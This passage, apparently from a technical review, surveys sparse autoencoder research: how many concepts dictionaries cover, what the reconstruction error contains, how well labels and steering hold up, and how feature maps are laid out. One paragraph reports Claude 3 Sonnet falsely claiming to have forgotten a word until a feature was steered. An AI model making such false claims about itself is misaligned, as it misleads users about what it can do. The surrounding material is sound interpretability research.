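A list of concepts that the model is known to represent gives a more direct test of coverage. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet then labelled each feature from texts that activated it, and a person judged whether any of the five labels identified the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the feature responded to. A label about mid-twentieth-century physicists such as Feynman would not count, but one about mid-twentieth-century physicists, especially Feynman, would just pass.

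The researchers applied this test to the boroughs of London. Sonnet could list all of them and name dozens of streets in many. Even the dictionary with 34 million features had a feature for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. The figure is approximate, because the test would miss a borough whose feature was only the sixth strongest or had a poor label. But a shortfall of about 40 per cent is still large, and the researchers concluded that the model contained many more features than they had found.

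*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested which concepts the dictionaries lacked, using between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each concept had a one-word name that rarely means anything else, and the paper counted how often that name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Some counts were too high, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb. Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a feature, and those that appeared rarely usually did not. The larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts, and the frequency at which a feature became likely was similar in all four categories.

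That frequency depended on the number of live features. In all three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have its own feature at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of live features)

In the largest dictionary, a concept has about an even chance of having its own feature if it comes up once in 12 million tokens, or about 83 times in a billion. Twelve million tokens of English is roughly the length of 90 novels of 100,000 words each. In the smallest dictionary, which has about a million live features, a concept would have to come up about twelve times as often to have the same chance. The chance rises gradually with the concept's frequency, along an S-shaped curve, and the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide when each frequency is multiplied by the number of live features.

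A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live features. Each activation in Qwen3 8B contains 4,096 numbers, so each feature needs 4,096 encoder weights and another 4,096 for its direction. A billion features would take about 8 trillion weights, a thousand times as many as Qwen3 8B has. If many of the features died, as they did in the largest Claude dictionary, the dictionary would need even more.

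The amount of training text would have to grow as well. In the 40 billion tokens behind the GPT-4 dictionary, such a concept would appear only about 40 times. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE must encounter every concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the training text must grow in proportion to the number of features. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth for GPT-4, where sixteen times as many features needed about six times as much text before the loss stopped improving. They add that this slower growth cannot continue indefinitely, because the amount of text per feature would shrink towards zero. The loss may also level off before the SAE has learned the rarest features well, since they contribute very little to an average over all tokens.

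Zipf's law may explain the pattern. Among words and many other things, the second most common item tends to occur half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. If an SAE learns concepts in order of frequency, a dictionary with ten times as many live features would reach concepts about ten times as rare, which matches the results for Claude. Templeton and colleagues offer this explanation only as speculation. They also couldn't tell whether what matters is a concept's frequency in the SAE's training text or in the language model's, because the two texts were very similar.

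*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) develops the idea that dictionaries learn common concepts first into a general theory. It assumes that a model's representations consist of indivisible features, and predicts that a small dictionary recovers the most common ones, while a larger dictionary recovers those plus the next most common. The predictions held for dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into a single list of numbers. This makes it less likely that the Claude result was peculiar to one model or to concepts with one-word names. Even the largest of these dictionaries is much smaller than those for Claude, so the test provides little evidence about very rare concepts.

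A map made from an SAE is therefore likely to leave out rare concepts first. A larger dictionary adds less common concepts, but reaching each rarer group takes a much larger increase in size than the last. This matters for charting ideas because a new or specialised idea may be rare in the training text even if it is important.

### Missing features and missing information

A concept without a feature of its own may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which two features could identify together, one for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York state. Similarly, a dictionary with no feature for the borough of Hackney could represent it by combining a feature for London districts with one for places in the east of the city. A search of the labels for "Hackney" would find nothing, even though the active features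 together identified it.

The information may also be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Every activation equals its reconstruction plus an error, and the language model normally uses the whole activation. So the model may have a concept even if the dictionary has no feature for it, as the London boroughs example shows.

### What the reconstruction error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error consists of concepts that a larger dictionary would pick up. Suppose that an activation x is the sum of two concepts,

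x = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂

where the directions d₁ and d₂ are at right angles and have length 1. If the dictionary contains only d₁, the reconstruction is s₁d₁ and the error is s₂d₂. The strength s₂ is the inner product of d₂ and x, so the error equals (d₂ · x)d₂. One can compute this from x with a fixed grid of weights that is the same for every activation, which makes it a linear function of x. Missing concepts should therefore leave an error that is largely predictable in this way.

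The researchers ran 300 long texts through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected the errors of the published SAEs. They fitted a grid of weights to predict these errors from the activations, using 150,000 activations for fitting and 97,000 others for testing. The grid predicted about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15 to 72 per cent across SAEs. It did more than correct for reconstructions that were too weak. Those in Gemma Scope were about 10 per cent shorter than the original activations, but if the grid had only corrected their length, the predicted errors would have pointed in the same direction as the activations. The cosine between the two was only about 0.5.

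This predictable part shrank as the dictionaries grew, which fits the idea that it contains concepts that don't have a feature yet. Engels and colleagues call the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew from 16,000 to a million features with a similar number active. In other layers it fell somewhat, though there were fewer SAEs to compare. The middle-layer result agrees with the floor in the formula for GPT-4, which another team found using a different SAE design.

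Larger dictionaries also had relatively large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues could predict much of the token-to-token variation in a large SAE's errors by multiplying a smaller SAE's errors by a constant. Adding features thus reduces the average error, but mostly the same tokens remain relatively hard to reconstruct.

It is less certain what the nonlinear error consists of. To see whether it contained undiscovered features, the researchers trained one new SAE on it and another on the linear part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the one trained on the linear part. Its features also scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of how well people or models could describe them. These differences suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered concepts,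 but they are too small to show that it contains none.

Poor feature selection by the encoder explains little of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary's directions but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of them. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear error barely changed. Reconstructions from earlier parts of the model predicted more of it, between 4 and 14 per cent each.

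Engels's later thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), suggested that SAEs miss whole regions of activation space because these contain dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens. SAEs favour few active features, so they are badly suited to finding dense ones. McDougall and colleagues discouraged dense features further by adding a penalty to the Gemma 3 SAEs that can remove every feature active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Frequent features scored slightly worse on their automated test of labels, so removing them makes a dictionary easier to read. If Engels is right, though, it could also leave more of the activation in the reconstruction error.

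Both parts of the error worsen the language model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Gao and colleagues measured the total effect for GPT-4 by replacing its activations with the reconstructions of the 16-million-feature SAE. On a common measure, the SAE preserved 98.2 per cent of the model's performance, but the baseline for that measure is very low because it sets the activations to zero, which ruins the model's predictions. The researchers preferred to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that predicts equally well. With the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's training computation.

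Some of this loss arises because the later layers were trained on the original activations, not on reconstructions. Engels kept the SAE fixed and retrained the surrounding parts of the language model to use its output, which closed between 30 and 55 per cent of the gap. The model then runs better on the reconstructions, but the features describe a slightly altered model.

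## How well features match their labels and affect behaviour

Training gives each feature encoder weights and a direction, but no label. Before a feature can go on a map, someone has to work out what it responds to. A label that fits a few striking examples may not fit the rest of the feature's activity. Even when the label is right, the language model may make little use of the feature.

### Four claims about a feature

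Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that different claims about a feature need different evidence. For example, labelling a feature "positive sentiment" could mean that it is active on cheerful text and little else, or that it can be used to sort good reviews from bad ones. It could also mean that the model relies on the feature when it judges a review, or that strengthening the feature is a good way to make the model write more cheerfully.

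| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The label predicts when the feature is active | Correct predictions on unseen texts, including near misses |
| The feature predicts a property of the text | Accuracy on unseen texts, compared with a classifier that uses the original activations and the same examples |
| The model uses the feature | The predicted change in output when the feature changes, with checks for reconstruction error and for other routes through the model |
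| Changing the feature gives useful control | Better results than simpler methods, without much damage to other abilities |

A map of the concepts a model uses depends mainly on accurate labels and on the model using the features. Classification and control matter less directly, but researchers have most often compared SAEs with simpler methods on these tasks.

### How another model writes and scores a label

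Nobody can read examples for millions of features, so language models write most of the labels. Korznikov and colleagues followed a typical procedure for 200 random features from each of their SAEs. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, up to 15 of the passages that activated it most and prompted the model for a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to predict which of 100 test passages activated the feature. Half of them did, so guessing would get about 0.5 on the feature's score, which is the share of correct predictions. Features from a fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

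OpenAI's earlier method for neurons was more demanding. A model had to predict from the label how active the neuron would be, and the score measured how closely these predictions followed the real activity. Running this on millions of features takes a lot of compute. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests that need less compute, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues introduced in 2024. In the detection test, the judging model picks out the passages that contain activating tokens. In the fuzzing test, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. Fuzzing therefore checks where in a passage the feature is active, and its scores correlate with those of OpenAI's method.

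A poor label can still score well on such tests. If a feature responds only to dogs but is labelled "pets", a test with 50 random inactive passages will probably include few about cats or hamsters, so the label will score well. To expose the mistake, the test must include passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work on "descriptive collision", in which a plausible description of one feature also fits unrelated features.

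The even split between active and inactive passages also makes the task easier than using labels to search a collection. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and a judge using its label correctly classifies 90 per cent of active passages and 90 per cent of inactive ones. In a collection of 100,000 passages, the judge would find 90 of the 100 active passages and wrongly pick 9,990 others. Fewer than one in a hundred of the chosen passages would activate the feature, even though the label would score 0.9 on a balanced test.

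### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues examined how well a label fits at different strengths. One of their examples, from the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, is a feature that they labelled as references to the Golden Gate Bridge. They gave Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, about 1,000 pieces of text on which the feature was active and asked it to rate each on a scale from 0 to 3:

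| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label has nothing to do with the text |
| 1 | The label is related to the text, but only vaguely or not near the active token |
| 2 | The label is loosely related to the active token, or fits the text near it |
| 3 | The label cleanly fits the active token |

They did the same for features labelled as brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. All four labels fitted well when the features were strongly active, but less well at lower strengths. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks, and the transport feature was weakly active on mechanics' instructions about which holes to put parts through. The team had picked these four features because they were easy to describe, so the ratings do not show how well a typical label fits.

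Features may fit their labels less well at low activation strengths for several reasons. Strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The SAE may have separated the concepts imperfectly, or overlapping directions may interfere. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strengths. Weak activity helps to place a feature among its neighbours on a map if it marks related ideas, but it is noise if it comes from interference. Templeton and colleagues found that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error, and they consider very weak activity unimportant.

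The ratings cover only texts on which the feature was active, so they don't show which mentions of the bridge it missed. Templeton and colleagues call a feature's ability to respond whenever its concept appears "sensitivity", and had no rigorous way to measure it at scale. Measuring it would require an unbiased collection of texts about the concept, and the label may be too broad to test the feature fairly. For example, a feature for the bridge as a tourist sight, labelled simply "Golden Gate Bridge", would seem to fail on engineering reports even if it was working perfectly. Feature absorption causes a similar problem, because a broad feature can be inactive on examples of its concept where a narrower feature is active instead.

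The team measured feature activations on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. The feature therefore responds to something more general than the English name. But an encyclopaedia's opening sentence mentions its subject very clearly, so this check does not show how often the feature misses passing or indirect mentions.

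A map has to be sensitive as well as specific. If features rarely activate without their labelled concepts but often miss them, a chart of a text is reliable where it shows a concept, but a concept missing from the chart may still be in the text.

### Labels for models that have learned nothing

If labels describe what a model has learned, they should fit badly when the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on three kinds of random ones. The first kind was the model before training. In the other two, random weights of the same typical size replaced the trained weights, either throughout the model or everywhere except the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger open model, wrote and scored labels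 for 100 features from each SAE.

As a control, the team also ran the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of each token's starting list, so the word "papers" got a different list every time it appeared. Labels for this control scored close to chance. Labels for the random models scored much better, and in many settings close to those for the trained models. The gap between random and trained models was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the pattern.

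A random transformer can produce features that are easy to label because it still receives real text. Each token still starts as its own list of numbers, even if those numbers are random, and much of that information survives the random layers. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for the token "papers", which a model can easily label. In the untrained version of the largest model tested, a feature for "trainers" was active whether the word meant tennis coaches, equipment for practising tasks or running shoes. In one of the randomised versions, a feature responded to the letters "lat" regardless of meaning, including in a newspaper's web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov.

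Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would distinguish the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, they took the passages on which it was most active and calculated the entropy of its activity across different tokens. Entropy is zero if all the activity falls on one token and rises as the activity spreads over more. It increased from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not increase with depth. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

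A high average label score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned. The scores still correctly measure how well labels fit features, since "the word 'papers'" is an accurate description of a feature in a random model. Heap and colleagues don't deny that SAEs find more in trained models, and their entropy results suggest that they do. To judge a map of concepts, it would help to know how many of its features respond to the same meaning in different words, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.

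### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. They tested labels, classification and editing on the SAEs from their reconstruction test. The directions in these SAEs either stayed fixed at random values or kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. They also tested a version whose encoder weights stayed at their random starting values, so training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the directions.

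When the directions had to stay near random ones, the average label score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training. This small difference is only weak evidence against the labels, because labels depend on when a feature is active, and the encoder, which determines this, was still trained. The version with random encoder weights tests labels more directly, and only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7. Labels therefore fit a trained encoder much better than a random one, although some random features also get good labels.

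For the classification test, the team looked for the single feature, or the five features, that best predicted a property such as a text's language, its news topic or the profession of the person it describes. The editing test used facts about places. For example, the team replaced some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model now output Japan as the country Paris is in but still output French as the language spoken there. The editing score averages how well the edit changed the intended fact and how well it left the others unchanged. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

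| Version of the SAE | One feature | Five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses the best random SAE for each test in its main comparison, but no single random version matches full training on all the tests. Across two models, three layers and several kinds of random SAE, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature classification and in 20 of 30 on editing, with three training runs each. So training helps, but by less than one would expect if good scores required features that match the model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any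 property by chance.

In the editing test, an edit that changed nothing would score 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for leaving the others alone, for an average of 0.5. The score of 0.55 for fixed random directions is therefore close to no effect. At a later layer of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained one, so the scores there do not distinguish good features from bad ones.

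The version with directions near random ones is harder to explain, since editing with it worked as well as with the trained SAE. Its editing score was still 0.68 when each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its random starting direction. As with reconstruction, even these SAEs may have learned faint versions of real concepts, because a direction can still tilt slightly towards one. The test also uses training examples to choose which features to swap, so many weakly aligned features may together produce an edit that none could produce alone. If so, good editing is evidence about the dictionary as a whole, but a map needs each feature to have its own meaning. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

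### The code-error feature

Studying one feature closely can rule out explanations that an average score would miss. Templeton and colleagues noticed that one feature in their one-million-feature dictionary was active when a short Python function for adding two numbers contained a misspelt variable, "rihgt" instead of "right". They then tested several explanations for why it was active.

The feature was active on the same typing error in Python, C and Scheme, even though Scheme's syntax is very different. It was inactive when "rihgt" appeared in walking directions in ordinary English, so it does not detect typing errors in general. It also responded to mistakes other than typing errors, such as code that divided by zero and a request to repeat a message −1 times. In the larger body of text, it was active on attempts to add a word to a number, assertions that 1 equals 2, and programs that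 ended with an error code. The researchers concluded that it represents a wide range of errors in code, though probably not all of them, and suspected that other features cover other kinds.

The evidence so far concerned only when the feature was active, so the team also tested whether it affected the model's behaviour. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a correct version of the adding function and a request to add 1 and 2, and fixed the feature at three times the highest strength they had seen in text. Claude continued with an invented error message. For the version with the misspelling, Claude normally predicted the error message that Python would give, but when the team set the feature to minus five times its highest strength, Claude gave 3, the answer the code would have produced without the mistake.

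Strengthening the feature made Claude treat correct code as faulty, and reversing it made Claude treat faulty code as correct. When the researchers reversed the feature and also added `>>>`, the symbol that marks a new line of input in Python, Claude rewrote the function with the correct spelling, though they warn that this result depended on details of the prompt. Together, these results are stronger evidence that the feature represents code errors than a matching label would be.

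A feature for addition was active on the names of functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function. When the researchers strengthened it while Claude worked out the output of a function that multiplied 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and said that the function returned a sum.

Most of these experiments used strengths that never occur in ordinary text. Negative strengths are always outside the normal range, because an encoder with a ReLU cannot produce them. Setting one subtracts the feature's direction from the activation. Templeton and colleagues usually had to go outside the normal range to get an interesting effect, perhaps because related features are normally active together and they changed only one. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. At around a hundred times the maximum, features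 typically reduced the output to nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. These experiments show what a direction can do at abnormal strengths, but they don't measure how much the feature contributes at its usual strength.

### Changing a feature without losing the rest of the activation

The simplest way to steer a model would be to encode an activation, change one feature's strength, decode the result and pass it to the next layer. But this would also discard whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so any change in behaviour could come from the edit, the missing part or both. GPT-4's predictions were much poorer when it used reconstructed activations, which shows that the missing part matters.

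Templeton and colleagues avoided this by keeping the reconstruction error and adding it back after the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues write the method as

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here h is the original activation, h′ the edited one, z the list of feature strengths, z′ the same list after the change, and D the grid of all the feature directions. Only the features that change contribute to the second term. If feature i alone changes, the formula becomes

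h′ = h + (new strength − old strength) × direction of feature i

Suppose an SAE reconstructs the activation (2, 0.5) as (1.6, 0), using one feature with direction (1, 0) at a strength of 1.6. The error is (0.4, 0.5). Doubling the feature's strength and adding the error back gives (3.6, 0.5), so the second number is unchanged. Using the new reconstruction without the error gives (3.2, 0), so the second number becomes 0 although the edit only affects the first. With no edit, adding the error back gives the original activation, but leaving it out gives (1.6, 0).

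Even when the error is kept, a very strong edit, or one that combines features that never occur together in text, can put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend comparing an edit with random changes of the same size, and trying strengths that occur naturally.

### Whether the model uses the feature

An edit can have exactly the predicted effect even though the model normally takes a different route to the same output. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified case based on work by Makelov and colleagues. Imagine an activation with three numbers and a later layer that adds up the second and third:

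output = second number + third number

Input A produces the activation (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The difference between the outputs comes entirely from the third number. The first number also differs between the inputs, but the later layer does not use it. The second number would affect the output, but it is zero for both inputs.

A feature whose direction points equally along the first and second numbers is active on A and inactive on B, so it passes as a detector. Copying its strength from A to B changes B's activation to (1, 1, 0) and B's output from 0 to 1, so the feature also passes as a lever. But the third number, which the model actually uses, has not changed. The edit took information from a number that the model ignores and wrote it into one that the model had not been using. Conversely, if a model represents the same information in two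 places, removing a feature that it uses may have no effect.

Two experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet give reasons to interpret real features cautiously. In the first, a user asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, which is impossible for a transformer. Strengthening a feature for internal conflict made Claude admit this and reveal the word. Strengthening a different feature, for openness and honesty, also led to a truthful answer. Both features can therefore change the answer, but this alone doesn't show which of them, if either, governs the usual behaviour. In the second experiment, on two prompts, Templeton and colleagues removed features at their natural strengths and measured how much the output changed. The size of a feature's effect had a correlation of only 0.12 with its strength, compared with 0.81 for an estimate based on how sensitive the output was to each feature.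 The strongest features on a token therefore don't necessarily have the largest effect on the output.

Researchers can also examine a feature's possible effects without running any text through the model. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared each feature's direction with the model's weights for scoring every possible next token, to find which tokens the feature would make more likely. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the top ten included "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest". Liu and Deng classed a feature as semantic if its top tokens had similar spellings and similar starting lists, and its influence was concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24 per cent of the features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B met these criteria, and 26 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. These shares depend on cut-offs that the researchers set at the median values of one chosen layer,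 so they are not a count of the meaningful features.

To check whether these predictions held in the running model, the researchers removed 100 semantic features per layer, each on the text that activated it most. They measured the change in the score of the feature's top token, which the model converts into a probability. They compared this with the effect of removing a feature of matched size that was active at the same position but had failed the test. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Removing it typically changed the score by 0.8 to 7.1 points, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other feature.

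This is good evidence that many features affect the output as their weights suggest, at strengths that occur in real text. The evidence covers only features that favour particular tokens. A feature that fails the test may do something else, such as changing which earlier words a later layer attends to. Liu and Deng argue that labels based on activating text miss this kind of role because they describe when a feature activates, not what it does.

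### Comparisons with probes and plain directions

Researchers who already know which concept they want can look for it without an SAE. They can collect examples with and without the concept and train a probe, a simple classifier that works on the original activations. To steer the model, they can subtract the average activation on the examples without the concept from the average on those with it, then add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model runs. Changing one SAE feature by a fixed amount also adds a multiple of one direction, provided the edit preserves the reconstruction error, but that direction comes from the SAE.

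Whether SAE features improve classification depends on how good the alternative is. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), whose work Lamsiyah and colleagues summarise, trained probes on SAE features from Gemma 2 9B and repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B. SAE probes seemed better than ordinary probes when they could combine features from several tokens, but much of this advantage disappeared when the ordinary probes could combine tokens too. Gallifant and colleagues reported better results for SAE classifiers, but compared them with probes that used only the last token. The two studies also chose features and trained classifiers in different ways, so the choice of comparison may not explain the whole disagreement.

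On steering, Korznikov and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which even simple baselines reportedly outperform SAEs. They also cite the negative results on practical tasks that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in March 2025. CLaS-Bench, which Gurgurov and colleagues released in 2026, is a more recent comparison of methods for making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, with results averaged over 32 languages. The score combines how often the answer is in the right language with how relevant it is to the question, and is low if either part is low. A method that always produced the right language but got only 25 out of 100 for relevance would score 40.

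| Method | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons (LAPE) | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference between average SAE features | 42.3 |
| Direction from linear discriminant analysis | 23.6 |
| Direction from principal component analysis | 15.1 |

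The plain difference between averages scored twice as high as its SAE counterpart, and asking for the language also beat the SAE. The SAE method added the reconstruction error back, so losing that part of the activation cannot explain the gap. However, the plain method worked at layer 20 and the SAE method at layer 25, and SAEs were available at only five layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the plain method performed better as a whole, but that the comparison cannot show that the dictionary caused the gap. Directions taken from the original activations do not always work well either, as the three lowest-scoring ones show.

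Templeton and colleagues got the opposite result when they had very few examples. For each of seven concepts, including sycophancy, secrecy and code errors, they built a plain direction from the same one or two examples that had been enough to find the corresponding feature. The plain direction steered about as well as the feature in two cases and failed in the other five. The comparison favoured the features, because the team had chosen cases in which the feature was known to work and adjusted the steering strengths by hand. They note that most applications have more examples, and that plain directions might then do as well or better.

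Even a successful edit may have little practical use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues, who strengthened groups of features in Gemma 2 2B to improve its judgement of whether sentences were positive or negative. The edit raised the model's score from 45 to 82 out of 100 with one wording of the question, but with another wording the model scored 86 before the edit and 89 after it. Other researchers found that constantly strengthening refusal features, to make a model reject harmful requests, could impair unrelated abilities.

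A probe is trained to detect one chosen concept from examples, whereas a dictionary has to describe millions of activations with no concepts specified in advance. Features can therefore be meaningful and correctly labelled even when a probe does better. But if a probe detects a concept more accurately than any small group of features can, the map represents that concept incompletely. The dictionary may have split the concept among many features, or left part of it in the reconstruction error. An inactive feature is then only weak evidence that a text lacks the concept, and a well-trained probe is a good way to check.

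That SAEs lose at steering is less of a problem for mapping, because the best direction for steering may mix concepts that a map should separate. For example, the best direction for making a model write in French may combine vocabulary, grammar, punctuation and the topics French texts tend to discuss, because all of these push the output the same way. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a probe or a plain direction when the target is known. They see a stronger case for an SAE when one set of features can serve many questions, or when researchers want to find concepts nobody has specified in advance.

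## How features are arranged: neighbourhoods, clusters and curves

An SAE numbers its features in an arbitrary order. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and the features numbered just before and after it need not be related to bridges. To turn this list into a map, researchers have to measure how far apart two features are.

### Distance between directions

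The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two features' directions:

cosine similarity = (d₁ · d₂) / (‖d₁‖ × ‖d₂‖)

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, because its formula divides by their lengths. It falls to −1 if the directions are opposite, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. Random directions in Gemma 2 2B are nearly perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.3 is very unlikely to arise by chance. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that features in Gemma Scope's dictionaries for this model lie much closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would.

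Templeton and colleagues used cosine similarity to explore the neighbourhoods of three features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Features for particular places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, were close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and nearby Solano County were further away. Features for tourist attractions in other countries, including the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, were further still.

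The features near one for immunology included a cluster about people with weakened immune systems. Features for colds, flu and other diseases lay on one side of this cluster, followed by features for immune responses and the organs involved. Features for antibodies and for techniques such as vaccination lay on the other side. Features for legal and social immunity formed a separate cluster far from the rest, although English uses the same word. The features near one for inner conflict were less clearly divided. Features for balancing trade-offs were close to those for opposing principles and legal conflict, and all of these were some way from features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt.

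Distance does not always separate the senses of a word so well. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, searched Gemma 2 2B's features for "fox". In multiple layers, they found a feature for Fox News, the American television channel, whose nearest neighbour was a feature for wolves.

These examples suggest that nearby features tend to be related, but they don't show how often this is true. Templeton and colleagues chose the three neighbourhoods, and people can easily think of a link between two labels once they know the features are close.

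### What a flat picture distorts

Any flat picture of the features must distort most of the distances between them. Most pairs of features are nearly perpendicular and therefore nearly the same distance apart, but at most three points in a plane can all be equally far from one another, compared with 2,305 in the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma 2 2B.

UMAP, the most common method, first connects each feature to its nearest neighbours, with stronger connections to closer ones. It then moves points on the plane, pulling connected features together and pushing others apart, until the connections on the plane resemble the original ones. UMAP sets the scale of distance separately around each feature, so a tight group and a loose one can look equally dense in the picture.

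UMAP's picture can distort distances even between close neighbours. Yan and colleagues give an example with three features about music albums, two of which are each other's nearest neighbours in the full space. They also offer an alternative, which covers the features with overlapping balls in the full space and draws a graph where each ball is a dot and a line joins two dots if their balls share a feature. One ball contained features for sugar, honey and bees, on the border between food and animals. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, UMAP showed features for everyday things in two large clusters, while the graph showed a number of smaller ones. Some of this difference may come from the settings, because by default the program shrinks the balls until none contains more than five features.

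### Layouts by direction and by label

UMAP can arrange any lists of numbers, so a feature map can use either the features' directions or embeddings of their text labels. The two kinds of map look alike, but a map of label embeddings places features according to what the labelling model wrote about them.

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) describes Concept Explorer, a browser for 36,864 features from the small open model SmolLM2. GPT-5 mini labelled each feature based on the 16 passages that activated it most. The browser arranges embeddings of these labels with HUMAP, a version of UMAP with several levels of detail. The upper levels show only landmarks, the points visited most often by random walks between neighbours. Selecting a landmark shows the features around it.

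Mistakes in the labels carry over into such a map. The passages given to GPT-5 mini marked the activating tokens with double angle brackets. Several of the resulting labels describe the brackets as part of the original text, for example by saying that keyboard keys and menu names appear "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". When Marcílio-Jr and Eler examined one landmark with 20 features around it, they found a group for placeholder markers and gave an empty pair of these brackets as an example. The map probably grouped features partly by a quirk of the labelling instructions.

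Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) seems to use directions. Goodfire, an interpretability company, noticed that features for special formatting tokens and for repeated parts of chat data formed isolated points or small clusters away from the main cloud. It suggested that these features might have unusually long vectors, or that the SAE and the model might have memorised text that appears in every chat. Vector length would matter only if the map used the vectors themselves and a measure that depends on length, which cosine similarity does not. The map also had clusters for cognitive biases, physics, programming and the sounds and letters in words. Goodfire left out about 3.5 per cent of the features because they were harmful or dead. It retired the SAE demo and programming interface in February 2026.

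Hussein and colleagues do not specify whether UMAP arranged their 16,384 Gemma features by direction or by label. A language model wrote both the feature labels and the cluster names. Readers can still use the map to look up features, but without knowing UMAP's input, they cannot tell whether the large programming region reflects how Gemma arranges its features or how similar the labels are.

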